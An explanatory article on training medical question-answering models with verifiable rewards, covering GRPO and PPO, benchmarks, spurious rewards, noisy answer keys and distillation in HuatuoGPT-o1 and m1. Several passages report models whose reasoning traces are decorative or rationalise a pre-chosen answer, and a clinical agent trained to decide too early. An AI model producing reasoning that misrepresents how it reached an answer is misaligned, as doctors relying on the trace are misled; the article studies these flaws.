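# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and reasoning models for medical question answering

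## Medical exam questions, reasoning models and rewards that can be checked

Medical question answering is a standard test of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher gives the model a written question about a patient or a medical fact, usually with a list of possible answers, and checks its answer against an answer key. Since late 2024, research groups have also used such questions to train models to reason in writing before they answer. A simple program rewards the model when its answer matches the key, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Exam scores have risen over the same period, and the strongest models now answer almost every question correctly on the best-known medical exam.

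*MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical question. A 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, has had burning on urination for a day. She has no fever and no pain when the doctor taps her back over the kidneys. The options for the best treatment are ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline, nitrofurantoin and "none of the above". The correct answer is E, nitrofurantoin.

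A doctor could reach that answer by elimination. The symptoms suggest a bladder infection, and the absence of fever and back pain makes a kidney infection, the main reason to choose an injected drug like ceftriaxone, less likely. Doctors usually avoid ciprofloxacin and doxycycline in pregnancy because they may harm the fetus. Ampicillin is safe enough, but the bacteria that cause most of these infections often resist it, which leaves nitrofurantoin. But a student who remembered only that this drug is used for bladder infections in pregnancy, or who guessed correctly, would get the same mark.

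When a language model writes out steps like these before its answer, the text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, across an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model has learned a good deal of medicine from textbooks, papers and web pages, and it can plausibly continue a sentence about nitrofurantoin. But because it was trained to produce likely text, it may follow an exam question with another exam question instead of answering it.

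Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples that show the desired output. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on exam questions paired with bare answers, and it could only answer directly, without reasoning. Training on examples that include worked reasoning teaches a model to write out its own. Paying doctors to write this reasoning is expensive, so developers commonly take the traces from a stronger model, a practice called distillation. HuatuoGPT-o1, an early medical reasoning model, learned first from traces written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

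Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, object that distillation makes medical research depend on expensive commercial systems, and that having people check every trace costs too much. The second objection seems more serious in medicine, because a trace can reach the right answer despite containing a false statement, and a model trained to imitate that trace learns the false statement too.

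Reinforcement learning needs no example traces. The model writes its own responses, a reward scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. In chatbot training, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, a rule or program that checks the response against a known answer. AlphaMed, the model that Liu and colleagues trained, received a reward of 1 when its response ended with the correct letter (E for the question about the pregnant patient) in the required format, and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty of −1 for any response that didn't use the prescribed tags to separate its thinking from its answer. Neither rule scores the medical content of the reasoning.

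A reward still has to become an update. AlphaMed used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model samples a group of *G* responses, eight in AlphaMed's case, and response *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then computes the advantage of each response, meaning how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

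A positive advantage makes every token in the response more probable, and a negative one makes every token less probable. Suppose that two of the eight responses about the pregnant patient choose nitrofurantoin. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so correct responses are reinforced more strongly when they are rarer. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update. The formula gives the whole response a single advantage, so a true sentence about kidney pain and a false one about drug resistance get the same advantage if they are in the same trace.

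PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used, trains a second network alongside the model to estimate the expected reward at each point in a response, and measures the advantage against that estimate. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same question.

Both algorithms also limit how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing the probability of any token. Without that limit, a batch of lucky guesses could shift the model too far in the wrong direction.

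### Why medicine borrowed the method from mathematics

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but kept most of its training method private. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 and described how it had trained the model. Medical researchers took particular interest in a sibling model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek had started from a base model and rewarded it for correct final answers, and the model developed long, structured reasoning without example traces or human preference data. Mathematics and programming suited this approach because a program can compare a number with the answer key or run code against tests. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both modelled their medical training on R1-Zero.

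Reasoning training of this general kind seemed to help with medicine too. The testing company Vals AI ran dozens of models on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam. On its *MedQA* leaderboard, DeepSeek-R1 scores 90.8%, against 80.9% for DeepSeek-V3, the model family from which DeepSeek built it. The o1 preview scores 93.0%, against 88.2% for a version of GPT-4o from the month before. These comparisons are loose because the companies changed more than one thing between releases. Still, a gain of about ten points on a medical exam made people curious about what would happen if the training questions were medical too.

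Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs medical questions with answers that a program can check, and ordinary clinical work supplies few of them. Two competent doctors may treat the same patient differently, and the patient's recovery may not settle who was right. Liu and colleagues raise this difficulty about preference data, because clinicians don't universally agree on what makes one response better than another. Exam boards deal with the problem by writing the case and the wrong options themselves and committing to one correct answer. MedQA alone has more than ten thousand public training questions, and a program can check each answer by comparing the letter the model chose with the letter in the answer key.

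Zhang and colleagues point out that a mathematics problem usually has a very large space of possible answers, whereas a medical exam question offers a short list. A model that guesses blindly on four-option questions receives the full reward a quarter of the time, and the training update then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the guess.

### The exams

Five sets of questions turn up again and again in this research.

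| Benchmark | Where the questions come from | Size | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing and board exams | 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development, 1,273 for testing | Four in the common version, more in the original |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams, covering 21 subjects | More than 190,000 | Four |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of published biomedical studies | 500 expert-labelled test questions, plus a machine-made training set | Yes, no or maybe |
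| MMLU-Pro, health part | A harder revision of a broad academic knowledge test | 818 | Up to ten |
| MedXpertQA | Expert-level exam questions in 17 specialties, some with images | 4,460 | Ten in the text part, five in the image part |

MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA test quite different things. A MedQA question describes one patient and asks about diagnosis or management, like the question about the pregnant woman. Most MedMCQA questions ask for a single fact. PubMedQA questions supply a study's abstract and ask whether it supports the study's own research question, so they test reading more than knowledge of how to treat patients. Papers often report an average over all three, which is hard to interpret because of these differences.

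The question sets also differ as training material. The PubMedQA training questions came from a program that turned abstracts into yes-or-no questions and picked the answers by looking for signs of negation, and Liu and colleagues regard them as noisy. Licensing exam questions are longer and were carefully written by people. MedMCQA's official test answers are secret, so researchers generally report scores on its public validation questions. Zhang and colleagues trained on the original version of MedQA because its extra answer options make it harder, then used the health part of MMLU-Pro to test whether the skill carried over to questions from other sources. Liu and colleagues class MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA as normal in difficulty, MMLU-Pro as hard, and MedXpertQA as harder still.

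### Where the scores stand

MedQA no longer separates the best models. Vals AI stopped running it on new releases and archived its leaderboard, last updated in April 2026. At that point o1, more than a year old, still ranked first with 96.52%, and nine models scored within half a point of each other. At least one later model very likely knew more medicine than o1, so the last few per cent probably depended largely on ambiguous questions, disputed answer keys and luck.

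Newer results are higher. In September 2026 OpenEvidence, a US company whose medical search engine serves over a million clinicians, reported a perfect MedQA score for a model called Darwin. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% (two mistakes), Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% (five) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1% (six). The set is about half the size of the standard MedQA test, so these scores are not exactly comparable with other published results. OpenEvidence had also announced a 100% score in 2025, but on the licensing examination rather than on MedQA. When it published the Darwin results, the company cautioned that the benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas doctors use these tools to aid their own judgement.

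In a broader comparison, *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) found lower scores. They tested fourteen models in late September, none of them Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 models. The best scores were 94.7% on MedQA, 83.8% on MedMCQA and 81.6% on PubMedQA. The weakest model got 67.5% on MedQA, above the human pass mark of 60%. The strongest beat the human-expert baseline on MedQA and PubMedQA. Every model scored between 5.5 and 16.2 points lower on MedBullets, a smaller set of licensing-style cases posted online since April 2022.

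The same model can get very different scores from different testers. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.3% on the Vals AI leaderboard, but it was one of the fourteen models that scored at least 67.5% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests. The gap is probably due to the wording of the prompt or the method of extracting the answer letter, and hardly to the model's medical knowledge. Vals AI reports a similar problem with another model, which kept leaving the letter out of its answers. Differences of a point or two between papers therefore mean very little.

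*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes PubMedQA, like MedQA, as a test near its ceiling, even though the top score is only 81.6%. The narrow spread of scores supports that reading. Nananukul and Kejriwal's fourteen models range from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, yet all of them scored between 74.8% and 81.6%. Reasonable readers will sometimes disagree with the annotator when choosing between "yes" and "maybe" from one abstract, and a bigger model can't do much about that.

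The best models still miss more than a fifth of the questions in MedXpertQA. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*, Darwin scored 72.8%, ahead of the rival models in the company's comparison. LLM Stats' *MedXpertQA* leaderboard lists a higher score, 78.4% for Meta's Muse Spark, with the next model at 67.3%. Testers may use the text part, the image part or both, so these numbers aren't enough to rank Muse Spark above Darwin.

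Much of the detailed public evidence about how RLVR affects medical models comes from systems well below the current best. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The companies behind most of the models at the top of these tables publish far less about their training. A weakness in a 3-billion-parameter model may or may not persist in a much larger one.

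High scores don't show whether the models have gained clinical judgement or exam technique. The exam question about the pregnant woman gives every relevant finding and a short list of drugs. A doctor seeing her has to think to ask about fever, decide whether to test her urine, find out about allergies, and come up with nitrofurantoin unprompted. Training on the exam version might improve all of these skills, or it might mainly improve choosing among listed options. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that every model they tested did worse when they removed the options.

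It is also unclear whether the model uses the written reasoning to reach its answer. The verifier checks the answer letter, so a trace that works through the case earns the same reward as one that justifies an answer the model had already chosen. At one stage of training, Zhang and colleagues' model began stating the answer at the start of its trace and explaining it afterwards. A doctor who reads the trace to decide whether to trust the prescription needs to know which kind of trace it is, and the text alone may not show this.

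## What a reward for the right answer can and cannot teach

A verifier that checks only the answer letter can indirectly improve a model's reasoning, to the extent that traces with good reasoning reach the right letter more often than other traces do. Within a single training group, the reward can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right letter, but averaged over many groups, it often favors good reasoning.

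### One group of eight responses

Suppose a model samples eight responses to the earlier exam question about the pregnant woman with a bladder infection. Four choose nitrofurantoin, the correct answer. Two of those four are sound, meaning that their medical statements are true and together support the answer. The other two eliminate options and reach the right answer by luck. One of them might rule out ampicillin on the false grounds that penicillins are dangerous in pregnancy, then pick the most familiar name left. Of the four wrong responses, three reason badly, and one reasons correctly to nitrofurantoin but writes D instead of E.

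The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the GRPO formula gives every correct response an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1.

| Reasoning | Final letter | Number of responses | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 2 | +1 |
| Lucky elimination | Right | 2 | +1 |
| Sound | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Unsound | Wrong | 3 | −1 |

Training reinforces the false claim about penicillins as much as the true statements in the sound traces. It also makes a good piece of clinical reasoning less likely because its last character is wrong. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, accept the penalty for that error because a model should learn to report its conclusion correctly. They worry about responses that are right by luck, whose rewards they call spurious.

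An evenly split group like this one also has the most influence on training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the update from one question points from the average wrong response towards the average correct one, and that its size scales with the standard deviation of the rewards. With *k* correct responses out of *G*, that is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

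This gives 0.5, the maximum, for four correct answers out of eight, and 0.33 for one out of eight. The group with four correct answers therefore has the strongest possible effect on the model, but half of the answers it reinforces were reached by lucky elimination.

### Why sound reasoning can still win

The same table supports a partial reply. The three sound responses have an average advantage of +0.33 and the five unsound ones average −0.2, because two of the three sound responses reached the right answer, compared with two of the five unsound ones.

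Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this into a theorem. Let *s* be the share of traces that are sound, α the probability that a sound trace ends on the right answer, and β the same probability for an unsound trace. In a large group with mixed results, the expected advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

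If α is greater than β, the update favours sound reasoning on average, even though the verifier checks only the answer. If β is greater, training favours the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when a model has picked up a bias in pre-training that leads to right answers.

A reward for the right answer may favour a shortcut over sound reasoning, because a weak model that tries to work through a case will often fail. Suppose the model reasons soundly in 40% of cases and answers 90% of those correctly, then guesses among four options in the rest. It would score 51% overall. A memorised link between a few words in the question and a drug name would earn more reward if it were right 60% of the time.

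The experimental evidence is mixed and comes mostly from mathematics and logic. Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and had another model grade its reasoning traces. Among responses with correct answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the first training steps onward. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, trained a smaller mathematics model. Its accuracy climbed, but the share of correct responses with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. When they penalised those responses, the model improved more slowly at first and then overtook the version trained without the penalty. Rewarding correct answers reached by flawed reasoning seems to help a model while it can't yet solve the problems properly, but to hinder it later.

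The least encouraging result comes from a task with only two possible answers, true and false. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a reward for the final answer and the format. Correct answers rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but responses with both a correct answer and valid reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%. The share of correct answers that came with valid reasoning therefore barely moved, from about 20% to 24%. These figures also imply that β, the probability that an unsound trace reaches the right answer, went from at least 41% to at least 89%. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen as training proceeds, but here β rose so far that the reward could barely distinguish sound reasoning from unsound. The model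 was capable of better, since 76.1% of its responses had both a correct answer and valid reasoning when a theorem prover checked its steps during training.

All of these studies used language models to grade the reasoning. Ding and colleagues found that many such graders are too strict, flagging things like an unsimplified fraction, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. A rise in apparent quality may also mislead. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports that RLVR made each step in mathematics traces fit better with its neighbours, but this doesn't make the whole argument valid.

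### How the answer format changes the odds

The list of options affects β directly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40% of a model's traces are sound and that sound traces are right 90% of the time. The probability that a correct answer came from sound reasoning is then

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6\,\beta}$$

| What an unsound trace faces | β | P(sound given correct) | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, unsound |
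|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options left after elimination | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| A blind guess among four | 0.25 | 0.71 | +0.78 | −0.52 |
| A blind guess among ten | 0.10 | 0.86 | +0.97 | −0.65 |
| No options listed | 0.05 | 0.92 | +1.05 | −0.70 |

The reward favors sound reasoning in every row. But in the first row, nearly half of the rewarded responses are right by luck, and the push towards sound reasoning is only half as strong as in the last row.

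Guo and colleagues break β down further. With *n* options, they write it as

$$\beta = (1-\lambda)\,e + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where λ is the weight of blind guessing and *e* is the chance that a model with flawed reasoning still prefers the right option, which is high when the wrong options are easy to dismiss. So there are two ways to reduce lucky rewards, adding options and making the wrong ones more tempting. Guo and colleagues tried both with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Going from two options to ten on MMLU-Pro questions cut spurious rewards from 24.1% of sampled responses to 9.5%. Replacing weak wrong options in MedQA with ones that the models tended to fall for cut them from 26.0% to 11.0%.

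Removing the answer options altogether hardly helped, though by the same reasoning it should work best. When Guo and colleagues removed them from their MedQA training questions, the smaller model averaged 40.8% on five medical tests, compared with 40.9% after training on the original questions. The larger model averaged 50.5%, compared with 49.5%. Training with more tempting wrong options produced higher averages, 42.6% and 51.9%. Their explanation is that a good wrong option makes the model distinguish between conditions it would otherwise confuse, and an open-ended question doesn't. But four of the five tests were multiple-choice, which favors models trained on that format, so the comparison doesn't show which format produces better reasoning.

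### Questions that teach nothing, or only a letter

Unanimous groups, which produce no update, are common. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, all *G* responses get the same reward with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight responses, all are right or all are wrong less than 1% of the time when *p*, the probability of a correct response, is 0.5, and 66% of the time when *p* is 0.95 or 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the measured difficulty of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no training signal for this reason. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, proposes discarding such questions and sampling more until every question in the batch has both right and wrong responses.

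That saves computing time, but it can't repair reasoning on questions that the model already gets right. If all eight responses choose nitrofurantoin and five of them rely on the false claim that penicillins harm the fetus, the reward can't correct those five. Wen and colleagues found something similar on their easier training questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most of them correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

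Multiple choice creates a different problem when questions are too hard for the model. A model that cannot solve an open-ended mathematics problem will usually get all eight responses wrong, so the question produces no update. But if it guesses on a four-option medical question, all eight responses will be wrong in only 10% of groups. Most of the other groups produce an update, even though none of the responses was sound and the model can learn little from them except the correct letter. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined questions that models persistently failed to learn. Even responses with the right answer often contained serious errors, and their reasoning stayed poor throughout training.

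### Wrong and outdated answer keys

The discussion so far has assumed that the answer key is right. If the key wrongly listed ampicillin for the pregnant patient, responses that chose ampicillin would be rewarded instead of sound ones. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that a model can produce in its own samples from those it can't. A model may never produce a wrong number listed in a mathematics key, in which case all its responses fail and the question provides no training signal. But a wrong letter in a medical key is always one of the listed options, so a model that guesses will eventually choose it and be rewarded.

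According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a faulty verifier merely slows learning if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but reverses learning if it accepts wrong answers more often. A typical exam key easily meets the first condition over the whole question set, but not on the questions where the key is wrong, because the same mistake recurs every time one of them comes up. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) make a similar objection to studies that treat errors as random flips of the reward.

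Zhu and Kang overturned an earlier finding that RLVR works nearly as well when the answer key is completely wrong. They rechecked the supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16% were right. After they removed those, a mathematics model trained on wrong answers scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct answers. When only a tenth of the answers were wrong, the gap was 1.5 points.

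In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) directly tested how wrong labels affect training on a medical task. They audited MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models compute clinical risk scores from patient notes and whose labels came partly from GPT-4. At least 27% of its test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute. One script, for example, counted a value twice when adding up a coma score. The researchers then trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, one on the original labels and one on recomputed labels. On 50 cases that doctors had worked out themselves, accuracy rose from 28% to 38.4% with the original labels and to 51.9% with the recomputed ones. The two sets of labels disagreed most on these cases, so the gap overstates the usual effect. On 887 test cases scored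 against the recomputed labels, the gap was 8.7 points.

Exam keys are probably much cleaner than that, but they do contain errors. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) had at least three raters check each MedQA test question for missing information, wrong labels and multiple acceptable answers. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician reviewed samples from four question sets and found one question that referred to a missing summary and another whose four options were just the letters A, B, C and D.

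An answer key can also go out of date. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended daily low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties at raised risk of heart disease, and in 2022 it changed this to an individual decision. A model trained on an exam question written before the change would lose reward for following the newer advice.

### How far medicine can be verified

Mathematics has some of these problems too. Zhu and Kang found that the answer key omitted valid answers for 9% of the problems in the set they rechecked. Still, a mathematics problem usually contains what a solver needs, and a model can sometimes find a valid route by trying many times. In medicine, a model can't deduce from the patient's symptoms that nitrofurantoin is suitable at 22 weeks of pregnancy. It has to recall that fact, and if the fact never appears in a sampled response, the reward can't reinforce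 it. When the model does recall it, one line of reasoning may be enough. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their model's traces were much shorter than those in mathematics, and suggested that exam questions may require less reasoning.

Treatment decisions raise a harder problem because competent doctors can disagree about them. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, point out that the treatment in a cancer patient's record is what one oncologist chose after weighing effectiveness against side effects, other illnesses and the patient's wishes, and that other choices may have been just as good. In Wen and colleagues' terms, this lowers α. If two treatments are equally good and the answer key lists only one, a model that reasons perfectly may earn the reward only half the time, and a model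 that takes a shortcut by imitating the habits of whoever wrote the key could earn it more often.

Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues treat verifiability as a continuum that depends on how clearly and reliably a training system can check whether the model did what good care requires. A risk score with a published formula is highly verifiable if the inputs are right. A diagnosis is often easier to verify than a treatment, which is why much of the clinical work with reinforcement learning has focused on diagnosis. A multiple-choice exam answer is trivial to check against the key, but this shows only whether the model agrees with the key.

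Sometimes a model should gather more information before it acts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter medical model worked through simulated cases and could request findings before acting, with a small reward penalty for each request. Training with GRPO on the final outcome alone often raised the average reward but taught the model to ask too little. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the best possible strategy gathered four findings before choosing emergency treatment, while the trained model made its decision after one. The held-out diagnostic set contained only two high-risk cases, too few to show how often this would happen. Training favored early decisions because they were usually good enough in common cases and each extra question reduced the reward.

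## Training on searched and distilled reasoning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already produces, so many developers first give the model worked examples to imitate. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, did this for HuatuoGPT-o1 in December 2024. They had GPT-4o search for reasoning that led to the right answer, trained their own model to imitate it, and then applied reinforcement learning.

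### From exam questions to open problems

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA. They wanted hard questions without answer options to guess from. They dropped questions that three small language models all answered correctly, short questions, and questions that asked for the incorrect option. GPT-4o then removed questions that seemed too simple or might have several right answers, and rewrote the remaining 40,000 or so as open-ended problems, each with a short reference answer.

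In one of these problems, a 51-year-old man has two months of worsening breathlessness, an irregular heart rhythm and a weakly pumping heart. The model must, unaided, name the most likely cause of his heart condition. The reference answer is chronic supraventricular tachycardia, a persistently fast heart rhythm.

Open-ended answers are harder to check than multiple-choice letters. For the exam question about the pregnant woman, "Macrobid" would be as good an answer as "nitrofurantoin" because it is a brand name for the same drug. Chen and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o as the verifier. It receives the model's response and the reference answer, but not the question, and returns "True" or "False".

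### Searching for a trace

GPT-4o also wrote the reasoning. For each problem, it produced a first trace and an answer. If the verifier rejected the answer, the search program chose one of four strategies at random and prompted GPT-4o to continue: backtracking to an earlier point in the reasoning, exploring a new path, verifying the current reasoning, or correcting its flaws. GPT-4o could revise its answer three times before the search restarted, and the researchers discarded the problem after three failed attempts.

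GPT-4o could propose up to twelve answers to one problem, because each of its three attempts allowed a first answer and three revisions. If an unsound trace had a 5% chance of reaching the right open-ended answer, the chance of at least one success in twelve independent tries would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The search therefore weakens the protection against lucky answers that the researchers gained by removing the multiple-choice options.

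In all four strategy prompts, the researchers told GPT-4o that they had manually reviewed its reasoning and found the conclusion false, although the verdict came from the verifier. They also told it that its own check had to agree. GPT-4o then rewrote the whole successful search, including the incorrect attempts, as one stream of thought with words such as "hmm" and "wait", and wrote a final response based on the conclusion of that reasoning.

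GPT-4o changed course because it was told in the prompt that its answer was wrong, but the finished trace reads as if it had noticed its own mistakes. A model trained to imitate these traces is not told when its answer to a new question is wrong. It can learn to reconsider, but the traces are a poor guide to when it should. GPT-4o was also instructed to make the reasoning richer and more detailed when rewriting it, and the procedure included no check of the additions.

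### Fine-tuning, then reinforcement

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on about 20,000 of these traces. They used the other 20,000 problems for reinforcement learning with PPO, and also mixed 4,000 of the original multiple-choice questions and 5,000 non-medical questions into the training data. The verifier's verdict set the basic reward:

$$r' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the model did not reason before answering} \end{cases}$$

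The small reward of 0.1 encourages the model to keep writing traces even when its answer is wrong. The researchers also subtracted a penalty of 0.03 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model. This discourages large changes driven by a reward that is given only at the end of a response.

| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8B version | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MMLU-Pro, health and biology | GPQA, biology |
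|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before training | 58.7 | 56.0 | 75.2 | 58.2 | 44.1 |
| After fine-tuning on traces | 69.0 | 57.9 | 77.7 | 59.4 | 51.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.6 | 60.4 | 79.2 | 63.1 | 57.5 |

On MedQA, fine-tuning added 10.3 points and reinforcement learning another 3.6. The 70B model started at 78.4% and gained only 1.9 points from fine-tuning, then 3.0 from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's traces apparently helped much less when the model already did well. These scores are now out of date, since the leading models answer almost every MedQA question correctly.

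To find out which part of the training method mattered, Chen and colleagues trained other versions of the 8B model on the same material with less reasoning in it.

| What the model imitated | Average tokens written | MedQA after fine-tuning | MedQA after reinforcement learning | Average gain from reinforcement learning, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare exam answers | – | 60.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o's final response only | 82 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 1.1 |
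| GPT-4o's first trace, before any search | 281 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 2.6 |
| The full merged trace | 712 | 69.0 | 72.6 | 3.6 |

Fine-tuning on bare exam answers raised the MedQA score by only 1.3 points and slightly lowered the average over the five tests, so practice with the exam format explains little of HuatuoGPT-o1's improvement. The traces don't explain all of it either, because the model that imitated only final responses reached 65.2% on MedQA, gaining 6.5 of the 10.3 points that fine-tuning added. Averaged over the five tests, training on short traces did no better than training on final responses alone (61.0% against 61.2%), while training on full traces reached 63.0%.

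Reinforcement learning helped more when the traces were longer, but the experiment can't establish whether length was the reason. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning lets the model explore more and so gives it more ways to find a high reward. However, the traces also differed in quality and content. The short ones were GPT-4o's first attempts, some of which presumably ended in wrong answers, whereas the full ones had all passed the verifier and included examples of abandoning a bad idea.

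### How reliable is the verifier?

Chen and colleagues checked 200 verdicts by hand and found that GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time during the search and 94.5% during reinforcement learning. Exact matching, which looks for the reference answer's wording in the response, was right only 70.5% and 74.5% of the time. If the reference answer is nitrofurantoin, exact matching can reject the brand name "Macrobid" but accept a response that mentions nitrofurantoin only to rule it out. A Llama 3.1 8B model that the researchers trained on 20,000 scored examples also exceeded 90% accuracy, so GPT-4o isn't essential for this job.

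These error rates translate into a weaker training signal. Let *a* be the probability that the verifier rejects a right answer and *b* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. With a perfect verifier, a right answer earns 0.9 more than a wrong one. With an imperfect one, the expected difference is

$$0.9\,(1 - a - b)$$

If both error rates were 5.5%, the difference would be 0.80. With exact matching and error rates of 25.5%, it would be 0.44. So GPT-4o's mistakes would do little harm unless they recurred on the same questions, as errors in an answer key do.

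False acceptances are more of a problem in the search, which stops at the first answer that the verifier accepts. GPT-4o may give a dozen wrong answers to a problem it can't solve, and a single mistaken "True" puts one of them into the training data. *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes an apparent example. The problem asks for a treatment that is commonly associated with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, but that research has not shown to be effective. The reference answer is inhaled nitric oxide, but the final answer in HuatuoGPT-o1's data is early steroids, a treatment that the evidence supports.

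GPT-4o rewrote the questions, searched for the reasoning, judged the answers and composed the final traces. The reference answers came from exam writers, so they provide an independent check on the conclusions, but the reasoning has no such check. If GPT-4o has learned a false claim about a drug, it may put that claim in a trace, fail to correct it when revising and repeat it in the final version.

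Chen and colleagues also trained mainly on open-ended problems but tested only on questions with listed options. Their results therefore can't show whether the model became better at producing a diagnosis without options to choose from, which was the point of removing them. The scores also don't show that the model uses its reasoning trace to reach the answer. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning (2026)* reports a faithfulness score no better than chance for the 8B version.

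### Distillation without reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues needed a search to produce long, self-correcting traces because GPT-4o doesn't write them by default. DeepSeek-R1 does, so after its release developers could collect its traces directly. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *m1* and used no reinforcement learning. AlphaMed used reinforcement learning without such traces.

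Huang and colleagues began with 196,000 questions, over nine-tenths of them from MedMCQA. They removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models answered correctly, which left 37,816. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each, and they kept the 23,504 traces whose answers matched the answer key. Removing duplicates and overlaps with the test questions left 23,493. They also selected 1,000 of these, balanced across medical fields and source exams.

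The fine-tuning then minimised the usual loss for next-token prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of DeepSeek-R1's trace and answer, and π is the probability that the student model assigns to that token. Every token has the same weight, whether it belongs to a true sentence or a false one. Unlike GRPO, this method does not sample answers from the student and train it to make the wrong ones less likely.

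| Model | Training traces in m1 | MedQA | Average over ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted to reason | none | 64.5 | 53.4 |
| m1, 7B | 1,000 | 71.0 | 57.8 |
| m1, 7B | 23,493 | 75.8 | 60.3 |
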